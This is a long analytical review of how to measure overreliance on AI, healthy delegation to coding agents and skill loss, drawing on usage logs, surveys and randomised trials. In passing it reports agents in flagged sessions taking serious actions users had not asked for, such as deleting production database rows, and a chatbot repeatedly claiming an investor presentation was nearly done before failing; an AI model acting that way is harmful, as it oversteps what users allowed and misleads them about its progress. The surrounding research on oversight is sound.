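Overreliance outside the laboratory is therefore hard to measure, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this is a reason to work on the problem rather than assume it is small. They accept that the evidence of harm is limited and that many of the known cases are isolated. They attribute this partly to a lack of suitable measures, and they consider it risky to wait for clearer evidence when harms such as skill loss develop slowly. They add that regulators can't enforce rules about overreliance without a way to detect it.

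Some evidence about overreliance comes from 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Three language models labelled the reports, and a case counted as overreliance only if all three agreed. Such cases became more numerous as AI spread, but their share of all reported incidents stayed fairly steady. The rise could therefore reflect wider use of AI and more reporting, without any change in how readily people accept errors.

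Better models will make fewer mistakes, but that may not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will be more convincing and harder to spot. Better models also make acceptance rates less informative. If users accept 97% of outputs and 10% of outputs are wrong, they must be accepting most of the errors. But if only 3% are wrong, the same acceptance rate is possible even if users reject every error.

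Existing measures of overreliance come mostly from experiments in which an AI gives one piece of advice and a person accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues identify three ways this setup doesn't fit language models. A conversation often has no single moment of decision, since an early suggestion can shape everything the user asks afterwards. An answer may be partly right, and a user may adopt its structure while rejecting one of its facts. For tasks such as relationship advice, there may be no agreed standard for what counts as a wrong answer.

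To handle partial acceptance, they suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives, for example by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. This would capture more detail than a yes or no, but it doesn't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Suppose the customer service worker corrects the draft's one error by changing only "full refund" to "store credit", while a colleague rewrites half of the same draft in a friendlier tone but leaves the false promise in. Edit distance would make the colleague look less reliant, although she is the one who overrelied. Analysts would also need the final email to calculate edit distance.

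For subjects without clear right answers, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes, sometimes days or weeks later. They suggest defining overreliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired result. This avoids having to grade every answer, but it can confuse overreliance with bad luck, as when a job applicant follows excellent advice and loses to a stronger candidate. It would also miss overreliance by an applicant who followed terrible advice and was hired anyway. Their definition of underreliance requires that only relying on the model would have brought success. Overreliance needs a similar counterfactual condition, such as that the person would have done better by rejecting or checking the advice.

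Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking whether people click on sources, ask follow-up questions and feel confident in their answers. The experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues show why these signs need to be tested against known errors before anyone relies on them. Ibrahim and colleagues look to controlled studies with planted errors, rather than ordinary logs, to measure how closely people's reliance follows the model's correctness.

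## Judging whether delegation is healthy

A person can catch every error in the AI's work and still delegate badly, for example by handing over the tasks she is supposed to be learning. Analysts can use logs to measure how much work people hand over, but logs contain much less evidence about whether people chose to do so, got good results and could still take the work back.

### Five measures of delegation

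| Measure | What it records | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation share | The share of a person's sessions in which she asks for a whole task and adds little | The kinds of task she brings |
| AI autonomy score | A model's rating of how much the user left the AI to decide | How many choices the output involves |
| Turn duration | How long an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts | The speed of the model and the stakes of the task |
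| Approval setting | Whether the agent must ask before it acts | The product's default |
| Decision shares | How many decisions a model credits to the user and how many to the AI | Which choices the model counts as decisions |

The simplest distinction is between directive requests, such as "translate this document", and collaborative ones, in which the user works through a task with the AI. Anthropic's automation share combines directive requests with "feedback loops", in which the user asks for work and then sends corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. The customer service worker could therefore count as automating whether she types "perfect" or reads the draft closely and sends three corrections.

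The measures can give conflicting results. A translation request counts towards automation share, but translations get some of the lowest scores on Anthropic's five-point autonomy scale because the source text determines most of the choices. Apps, games and presentations score highest. Someone who stopped doing her own translation could have a high automation share and a low autonomy score.

Turn duration can be measured without a classifier, but it is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The longest turns grew much more, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. It partly reversed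 from mid-January, when the user base was doubling and people were returning from their holidays.

Run time also depends on what could go wrong. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents small jobs when working on production software, and one said a typical run lasted a few dozen seconds to a minute. Another let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes on prototypes. If a programmer finished a prototype and went back to production code, the agent's runs would get much shorter even if she trusted it as much as before.

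### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's study also compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

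Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she stops approving each one, she steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic thinks this indicates "some form of active monitoring", and argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

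This may be right, but interruptions could also increase without anyone watching more closely. Suppose users, however experienced, interrupt 3% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 13% when they don't. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, raising the auto-approved share from 20% to 40% would lift the overall rate from 5% to 7%. That would be half of the observed rise, and it would come entirely from people interrupting to object when they would once have refused permission.

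Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an agent may make more mistakes on them. For example, a new user's agent might go wrong in 5 turns out of 100, and she might stop it every time. A year later, on harder work, it might go wrong in 20 turns out of 100, and she might stop it in 9 of them. Her interruption rate would have nearly doubled, from 5% to 9%, but the share of mistakes she catches would have fallen from 100% to 45%.

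Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had received enough help to continue alone.

Users may turn off approval because the prompts annoy them. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A user who had tested the agent carefully could have the same setting as one who was tired of clicking.

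The most experienced users are also unusual. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent this heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

The number of interventions means little by itself. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as progress too. Interventions can fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes or rise because users catch more of them, and either can be good, so the analyst needs to know how many mistakes there were.

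### Supervision that interruptions miss

Interruptions are a small part of how people correct agents. In the public coding sessions in *SWE-chat*, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, usually by reporting a failure or asking for a correction after the agent had stopped.

The researchers also looked at "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that users saved to the project. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others. Yet a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it all. Other differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. But frequent pushback isn't enough to show that users are catching the problems that matter, because someone could repeatedly correct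 a program's appearance without ever checking how it stores passwords.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work and how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Greater autonomy was not associated with using more safeguards. The survey therefore found no sign, in approvals or safeguards, that people who delegate more make up for it by supervising more closely. However, it relied on self-reports, and although 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, it did not test whether those who delegated more also interrupted more.

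Careful work in one part of a session is also weak evidence of care elsewhere. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A user who comments in detail on some code may not have examined the agent's commands.

Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. New users with different habits could therefore shift a product's average autonomy considerably, even if the task mix stayed the same.

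Some people supervise agents without interrupting them. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who have one agent notice when another gets stuck, or review another's code and send it back until it passes. Some then review the result themselves, because they think people and agents catch different errors. A log would contain fewer human interruptions, even though the code had received more review. Whether the agent's review is enough depends on how often it misses the first agent's errors.

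People who trust an AI highly don't always give up control to it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which participants rated their trust in an AI and chose whether to reject its help, verify its work or delegate fully. In 79% of the trials with high trust ratings, they chose to verify or reject. An analyst who took a lack of full delegation as a sign of low trust would be wrong about most of the high-trust trials.

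### Do experts delegate more?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the least skilled users delegated the least, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This suggests that lack of skill is not the main reason people delegate.

A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change. It then credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

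This split fits the idea that people stay in charge of the goals, but it depends on how the model counts decisions that the user and Claude share. In the February study, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. A user who types "the second one" makes the final decision, but only from the options Claude chose. The split also doesn't measure whether she could have carried out the plan herself. A programmer who leaves the details to Claude to save time may have the same figures as one who has forgotten how to do that work.

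Chat users seem to keep a similar role. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that Shao and colleagues, who also used the company's data, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of Claude conversations. People usually adapted Claude's output, but varied in how much of it they understood. More than half of the conversations involved work that affects others or is hard to undo. Users' control over such work is reassuring only if they understand enough to direct it well.

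Anthropic also had Claude rate each coding user's expertise at the task from novice to expert. Each prompt typically led to five actions and about 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. This difference held within every kind of work and every band of estimated task value. About 15% of novice sessions reached "verified success", which required evidence such as a passing test, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher.

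Users who delegate more can also be more competent. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must apply can hand over a larger piece of work than someone who is still working out the rules. An analyst who treats long chains of AI action as a sign of dependence would flag many of the most capable users.

#### Two ratings from one transcript

This finding's weakness is that a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. It counted what the user asked Claude to verify as one sign of expertise and a passing test as one sign of verified success. Asking Claude to run the tests could therefore raise both ratings, even if the code was no better.

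Suppose there are 1,000 sessions, and the code works in half of them regardless of who the user is. Users ask for tests in 500 sessions, and only a passing test can verify success. The classifier rates the user as an expert in 70% of the sessions with tests and 30% of the rest:

| | With tests | Without tests | Verified successes | Verified success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated expert | 350 | 150 | 175 | 35% |
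| Rated novice | 150 | 350 | 75 | 15% |

The gap is about as large as the one Anthropic found, although the two groups produced equally good code. Running tests also makes Claude take more actions, so it could lengthen the expert chains too.

A session's success can also influence the user's expertise rating. The rating was based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. If a session goes badly because the user's first idea was wrong, Claude will correct her more, and she will look like a novice even though she might have looked like an expert in an easier session.

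To check its results, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, from people in similar occupations. It also compared some labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code contained recorded code changes. This supports the label for the type of work, but recorded changes don't show whether the user was an expert or whether the code did what she wanted. More expert users also had higher success rates (91–92% versus 77%) on a looser measure, which counts partial success and doesn't require hard evidence. The testing habit explains less of that gap, but the ratings of expertise and success still come from the same transcript.

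Rating expertise and success from separate evidence would make the analysis stronger. Analysts could rate people's expertise from their earlier sessions, or give them a short test, and judge success by whether the code was still in use a month later. If people who scored higher beforehand still delegated more and got better results, the link between delegation and competence would be much more convincing.

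### When the default changes

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. On 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began using "auto mode" by default. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

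The same setting is now much weaker evidence about the person. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 200 care enough to choose automatic approval, 100 care enough to choose manual approval, and 700 keep the default. Changing the default from manual to automatic raises the share with automatic approval from 20% to 90%, although nobody has changed their mind. An analyst who extended the February chart past August could mistake the effect of the company's decision for a large rise in users' trust.

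Auto mode also differs from the full auto-approval in the February study because the classifier can block actions. It may block commands that users would otherwise have stopped themselves, which would lower the interruption rate without making users any less attentive.

Analysts can still learn something from the settings if they treat the periods before and after 14 August separately, because users had to choose automatic approval before that date and have had to choose manual approval since. People who had pinned their own setting kept it, so analysts could follow them across the change, though these people are probably more attentive than most. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in to auto mode, so they can serve as a comparison group for a few weeks. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans, so the problem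 now extends beyond coding.

Giving up manual approval may not be unhealthy, since most testers in Anthropic's planted-command study approved the dangerous command. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. These figures cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, a person can delegate checking as well as the task, and this can be sensible if the checker is better at it than she is.

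### What users report about their skills

Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to their usage. For each person, the researchers sampled up to 20 sessions from mid-May to early June 2026 and calculated an automation share. People who delegated more felt more often that their skills were gaining value, and they were more optimistic about all six aspects of work in the survey, including meaning and contact with other people. Overall, 68% said they learned more with AI, and this figure was about the same however much people delegated.

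That is evidence against the idea that heavy delegators notice themselves learning less. But Anthropic says that the data "do not rule out skill erosion", because people were assessing themselves and because skills can erode even while they become more valuable. A programmer might learn to direct five agents at once, which employers might pay more for, while losing the ability to find a bug by hand. She could truthfully report that she is learning more and that her skills are worth more, and the survey would not detect the loss unless it tested her debugging.

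The flat result is also weaker than it looks, because a small sample of sessions gives a rough measure of someone's habits. If a person automates half of her work and the researchers have only five of her sessions, there is a 3 in 8 chance that her measured share will be 20% or lower, or 80% or higher. Errors like this make a real relationship look flatter. The same measure did detect the differences in optimism, so the errors don't hide every relationship, but they could hide a modest decline in learning among heavy delegators.

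The optimism may reflect enthusiasm, since people who like AI may both hand it more work and expect more from it. The results changed little after adjusting for how long people had used Claude, but that is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. Programmers and managers also made up a much larger share of the sample than of the US workforce.

#### A study of 51 daily users

Interviews can show why people keep delegating. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, conducted between April and July 2025. Several of the researchers were at Google. The primary participants, who all used a chatbot every day, recorded videos of their AI use, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices.

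Participants often linked sustained AI use to greater agency, by which the researchers mean the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. People described completing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, understanding their emotions and dealing better with others. Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions. One woman in Singapore credited AI with her better communication at work and her higher pay.

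These gains often mattered more to people than errors. A business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her much more in other parts of her life. She had taken over when it failed and had a reason to return, but an analyst with only her log might take her return as a sign of overreliance.

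Other cases would look healthier in a log than they were. One participant spent a long time revising emails with ChatGPT, which a classifier might label as healthy collaboration. But she said she was stuck in a loop and believed that whatever it wrote was far better than anything she could do. Another participant was pleased with how AI helped him analyse data, but he worried that he was losing mental agility after he had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

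Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may leave people able to do less later. The study recruited people who still used AI daily, so it could easily have missed those who felt less capable and stopped. It shows that delegation can feel empowering, which bears on whether people delegate willingly, but it did not measure what they could do without AI.

### A checklist for healthy delegation

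The amount of evidence needed depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests considering how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. For example, sending an email deserves more caution than drafting one. The paper also argues that trust should match the AI's real ability, and that a person can oversee only so many agents before fatigue and errors become a problem.

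That limit may already matter. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Someone with the skill to check a piece of work may not have the time, and then she needs a good way to choose what to read.

The following evidence would justify calling a pattern of delegation healthy:

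| Evidence needed | Can a log supply it? |
|---|---|
| The person chose to delegate | **Partly.** It can record a setting she changed, but not pressure from her employer or a lack of alternatives |
| The safeguards suit the stakes | **Partly.** It contains the agent's commands and approvals, but may not show whether a database was real or who reviewed the work later |
| The results were good | **Partly.** It may contain test results, but not a customer's reaction or a failure next month |
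| She notices important errors, or a reliable checker does | **Rarely.** This requires outputs with known errors |
| She delegates more where the AI is reliable | **Partly.** It shows what she handed over, but not what she kept, and experts have to check the outputs |
| She has time to check what matters | **Partly.** It shows how much the AI produced, but not her other work |
| She can take the work back, or someone else can | **No.** This requires a trial without the AI |
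| The pattern lasts, including among people who leave | **Partly.** It can follow active accounts, but not people who have gone |

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. This is a good sign of healthy delegation, but none of that work would appear in the agent's logs.

The customer service worker's employer could collect much of the missing evidence without reading more of her chats. It could check whether customers wrote back to complain, include a few drafts with known mistakes in a training exercise, and ask her to answer some complaints without the chatbot. If she caught the false refund promise but wrote slowly on her own, the firm might reasonably judge her delegation healthy, provided it could manage slower replies when the chatbot was down.

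## Judging claims of skill loss

Asking a customer service worker to answer complaints without a chatbot would measure what she can do alone. Her transcripts contain only what she and the chatbot produce together. Two people can make the same one-line request and get the same polished reply, even if only one of them could have written it without help.

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) describes a gap between observing how people use existing skills and observing how they form new ones. In Fan's notation, *Y* is what a person produces with AI, and *K*₀ and *K*₁ are their unaided ability before and after a period of use. Company logs contain *Y* for millions of conversations, but a claim about skill concerns the change in unaided ability, *K*₁ − *K*₀, which can fall while *Y* rises. Experiments measure unaided ability, though the ones Fan reviews had at most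 about a thousand participants.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and letting it go

Suppose the customer service worker could write a good reply to 80% of complaints before she had the chatbot, and can now manage 65% alone. She has lost some of a skill she had, but the chatbot may not have caused all of the loss. If similar workers without a chatbot fell from 80% to 75% because complaints got harder, the chatbot accounts for at most 10 of the 15 points.

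A new colleague has used the chatbot since her first day, and her unaided score has risen from 40% to 55%, but trainees who write their own replies reach 70%. She has failed to acquire a skill she would otherwise have had, and comparing her scores over time would not show this.

People also give up skills they no longer need. On a test, this looks the same as the first kind of loss. The two differ in how much harm they do, which depends on how often the AI is wrong or unavailable and on whether other skills build on the lost one. A calculator can handle fractions, for example, but a student who never learns them will struggle with algebra.

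### Signs of skill loss in a transcript

Analysts might look for several signs that a user is losing a skill or failing to learn it. Each has an innocent explanation, and the evidence that would decide between the two is usually outside the transcript:

| Sign | Rival explanation | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Her prompts get simpler | Newer models need less explanation | How well she briefs a human colleague on the same kind of task |
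| She keeps asking the same basic questions | Asking is quicker than memorising, or someone else shares her account | A short quiz on those questions without AI, and a record of who was typing |
| She pastes in a whole assignment | She has finished it and wants to compare answers | A dated draft, and her score on similar questions in a supervised exam |
| She makes fewer attempts of her own | She makes them in another program, or needs fewer because she has improved | The other program's editing history, and an unaided test |

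*When the Scaffold Stays On* uses competitive programming to test a version of the last sign. Its author, Song Yao, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where people solve practice problems and enter rated contests. Yao couldn't observe who used AI and instead looked for a pattern that AI help would tend to leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries. A programmer who was simply getting better could leave the same pattern.

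Yao separately analysed users who had reached either of two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Among the other users, a pattern one standard deviation stronger after ChatGPT's release was associated with rating gains about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among those who had reached the competitions, the relationship was weaker and could easily have been due to chance. Among recent entrants to one of the competitions, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with somewhat higher team scores.

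Yao suggests that the elite competitors practise with AI's help, while many of the others let it do the practice for them. That would explain the results, but the elite competitors had already passed qualifying rounds without AI, so they differed from other users in many ways. Codeforces' own contests are also unsupervised, so if people who practised with AI used it there too, their ratings would overstate their skill, and the true slowdown could be larger than 18 points.

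### Better practice and worse exams

The best-known experiment on this question took place in high-school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues compared about a thousand students who practised with a GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. The students then took an exam without AI. Fan gives the results relative to the students with no AI:

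| Practice tool | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving version | 127% higher | No detectable loss |

An analyst who saw only the practice records would have concluded that both tools were helping. Comparing the size of the practice gains wouldn't have revealed the harm either, since the tool with the larger gain did no detectable harm.

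Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar reversal within about 15 minutes. They ran three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers had given it the solutions. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

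| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Together with an attention check, this removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because weak participants could get answers from the AI and stay in the study. In the second version, the researchers used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The same problem could affect an analysis of logs that included only users who had completed a minimum number of tasks.

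Some of the remaining gap may reflect effort rather than ability. Participants lost nothing by skipping a problem, and those who had used AI skipped more often, although the difference in the second version could be due to chance. Someone who skips a fraction problem may still know how to solve it. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is also unlikely to erase an adult's knowledge of fractions, and more plausibly reduces their practice or their willingness to try.

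During practice, the AI group had solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group. A record of those sessions would have suggested that AI made people more capable and more persistent. The researchers tested people immediately, so they can't say how long the effect lasts. Fan describes a smaller trial, with 120 participants, that used a surprise test 45 days later. People who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

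### Ways of using AI that go with learning

If some ways of using AI preserve learning and others prevent it, analysts could look for those patterns in transcripts. Shen and Tamkin (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

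The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the marks (Shen and Tamkin give 17%). They were not significantly faster on average. But all of them finished both tasks, while four people in the control group ran out of time, so the AI group did better if judged only by the code.

Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and identified six patterns of AI use:

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
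|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI to write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

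The lowest scores came from people who asked the AI to fix or check their code, sending it five to 15 queries. A classifier that treated a long exchange as a sign of healthy collaboration would probably have rated these sessions well. The two highest scorers began much like the people who delegated everything, so an analyst who read only their first requests would have put them in the wrong group.

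Pasting the AI's code was also a poor indicator of how much people learned, since those who pasted it scored about the same on the quiz as those who typed it out by hand. Errors may have mattered more. The typical person in the control group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and the largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by working through the errors themselves. If so, users may learn little from a session in which everything works the first time.

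These patterns are promising, but there is little evidence for them. The 86% is an average of two people. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers. And Shen and Tamkin used the recordings to measure how long people spent actively coding, which a chat log doesn't show.

#### Evidence from other trials

Other studies found similar differences between people who asked for explanations and people who asked for answers. In the second fractions experiment, Liu, Christian and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI. The 61% who said they mainly got direct answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who said they didn't use the AI solved 89%. The groups had scored similarly on the pretest, so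 differences in starting ability are a less likely explanation. But the pretest had only three easy questions, and motivated people may have chosen to ask for hints or work alone.

Fan also describes a supervised trial with 211 students in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The average effect was positive in this trial and negative in Shen and Tamkin's, but asking for explanations was associated with better results in both.

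An experiment that changes how people use AI gives better evidence of cause than observing how they choose to use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which the researchers randomly varied the cost of asking for help. People asked more often when help was cheap. Their later improvement without AI was also smaller, at 1.32 on the study's performance measure, compared with 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.95 with no AI. One would expect this ordering if help displaced practice, but the difference between cheap help and no AI was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

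AI can also improve a skill by giving feedback on the user's own work. Fan reviews a trial of 968 adults in which participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The customer service worker might benefit in the same way if she wrote her own replies and asked the chatbot to criticise them. Her log would then show heavy use of AI for a task she was getting better at.

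### Experienced workers

Most of these experiments tested learners. There is less evidence that experienced workers lose skills, and the most prominent study comes from medicine.

In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

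The drop could mean that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without help. But nobody randomly assigned the procedures, and the mix of patients examined without AI may have changed once AI was available. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 15% of others. The whole drop could then occur with no loss of skill if the share of high-risk patients in unassisted procedures fell from 54% to 30%. That would be a large shift, and the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Still, seasonal changes or patient differences that the adjustment didn't capture could explain part of it.

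A newer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
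|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the results are also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some skill loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

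The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors did their unassisted procedures during a period when they were using AI for others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. It's also possible that a doctor who expects AI to help looks less carefully, without having lost the ability to look.

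The AI system's logs would not have shown any of this, because they cover only procedures done with AI. For the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, the logs would have included the 39.5% but not how the same doctors did without AI.

The evidence closest to the customer service worker's case is more encouraging. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study of call-centre staff by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), which found that when the AI assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned from the assistant's suggestions, although speed alone doesn't show that their replies were as good.

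An average can also hide opposite effects. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers drafted documents with or without AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did about as well as the control group on average, but more of them scored either poorly or well. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If both sets of juniors had produced equally good drafts with AI, their employer would have had no reason to treat them differently.

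### Three trials of AI built for teaching

These problems can also affect products built for teaching. Three randomised trials of such products from 2026 all found gains, of varying size, but the students' activity records would have been a poor guide to how much the AI had helped.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in some lessons for eight weeks. Students in those classes improved their scores on an independently run test by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

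In this trial's transcripts, students were trying to build understanding or skills in 91.4% of conversations by volume, and seeking direct answers in 5%. Guiding questions appeared in 76.4% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2.1%. The trial can't show that these good conversations caused the gain. Teachers planned the lessons, wrote starter prompts and led class discussions, so they may have been responsible for both the good conversations and some of the learning. The transcripts were anonymized to protect privacy, and students worked in pairs, so Google couldn't check whether the students who asked for answers learned less.

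The benefit was also larger for students who started with stronger mathematics skills, by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial skill. A student who started one standard deviation below average would therefore have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Averaging labels across all the conversations would hide this difference.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a study of 18 Tennessee middle schools where randomly chosen students used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor. Their mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without AI. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports that students mostly ignored the tutor, asked it off-topic questions or tried to make it give them the answers. An analyst who knew only that the students had an AI tutor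 and that their scores rose could easily have credited the tutor with gains that came mainly from ordinary practice.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own classes. Among 7,200 students, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. The researchers found no detectable change in engagement, which they measured with whatever records each course had, such as attendance, completed homework or time spent in the course software. A university relying on those records would have had little reason to think its students were learning more.

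### Using a small trial's findings on millions of logs

Suppose a trial finds that learners who ask an AI for finished answers do worse on a later test, and a company wants to use this result to estimate skill loss among its users. It would first need a classifier that recognises such requests in transcripts as well as people do. Automated classifiers can fall short of that standard. Fan reports a failed pilot in which a program used only the leading verb to sort descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking they required. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but only moderately with the program (0.49).

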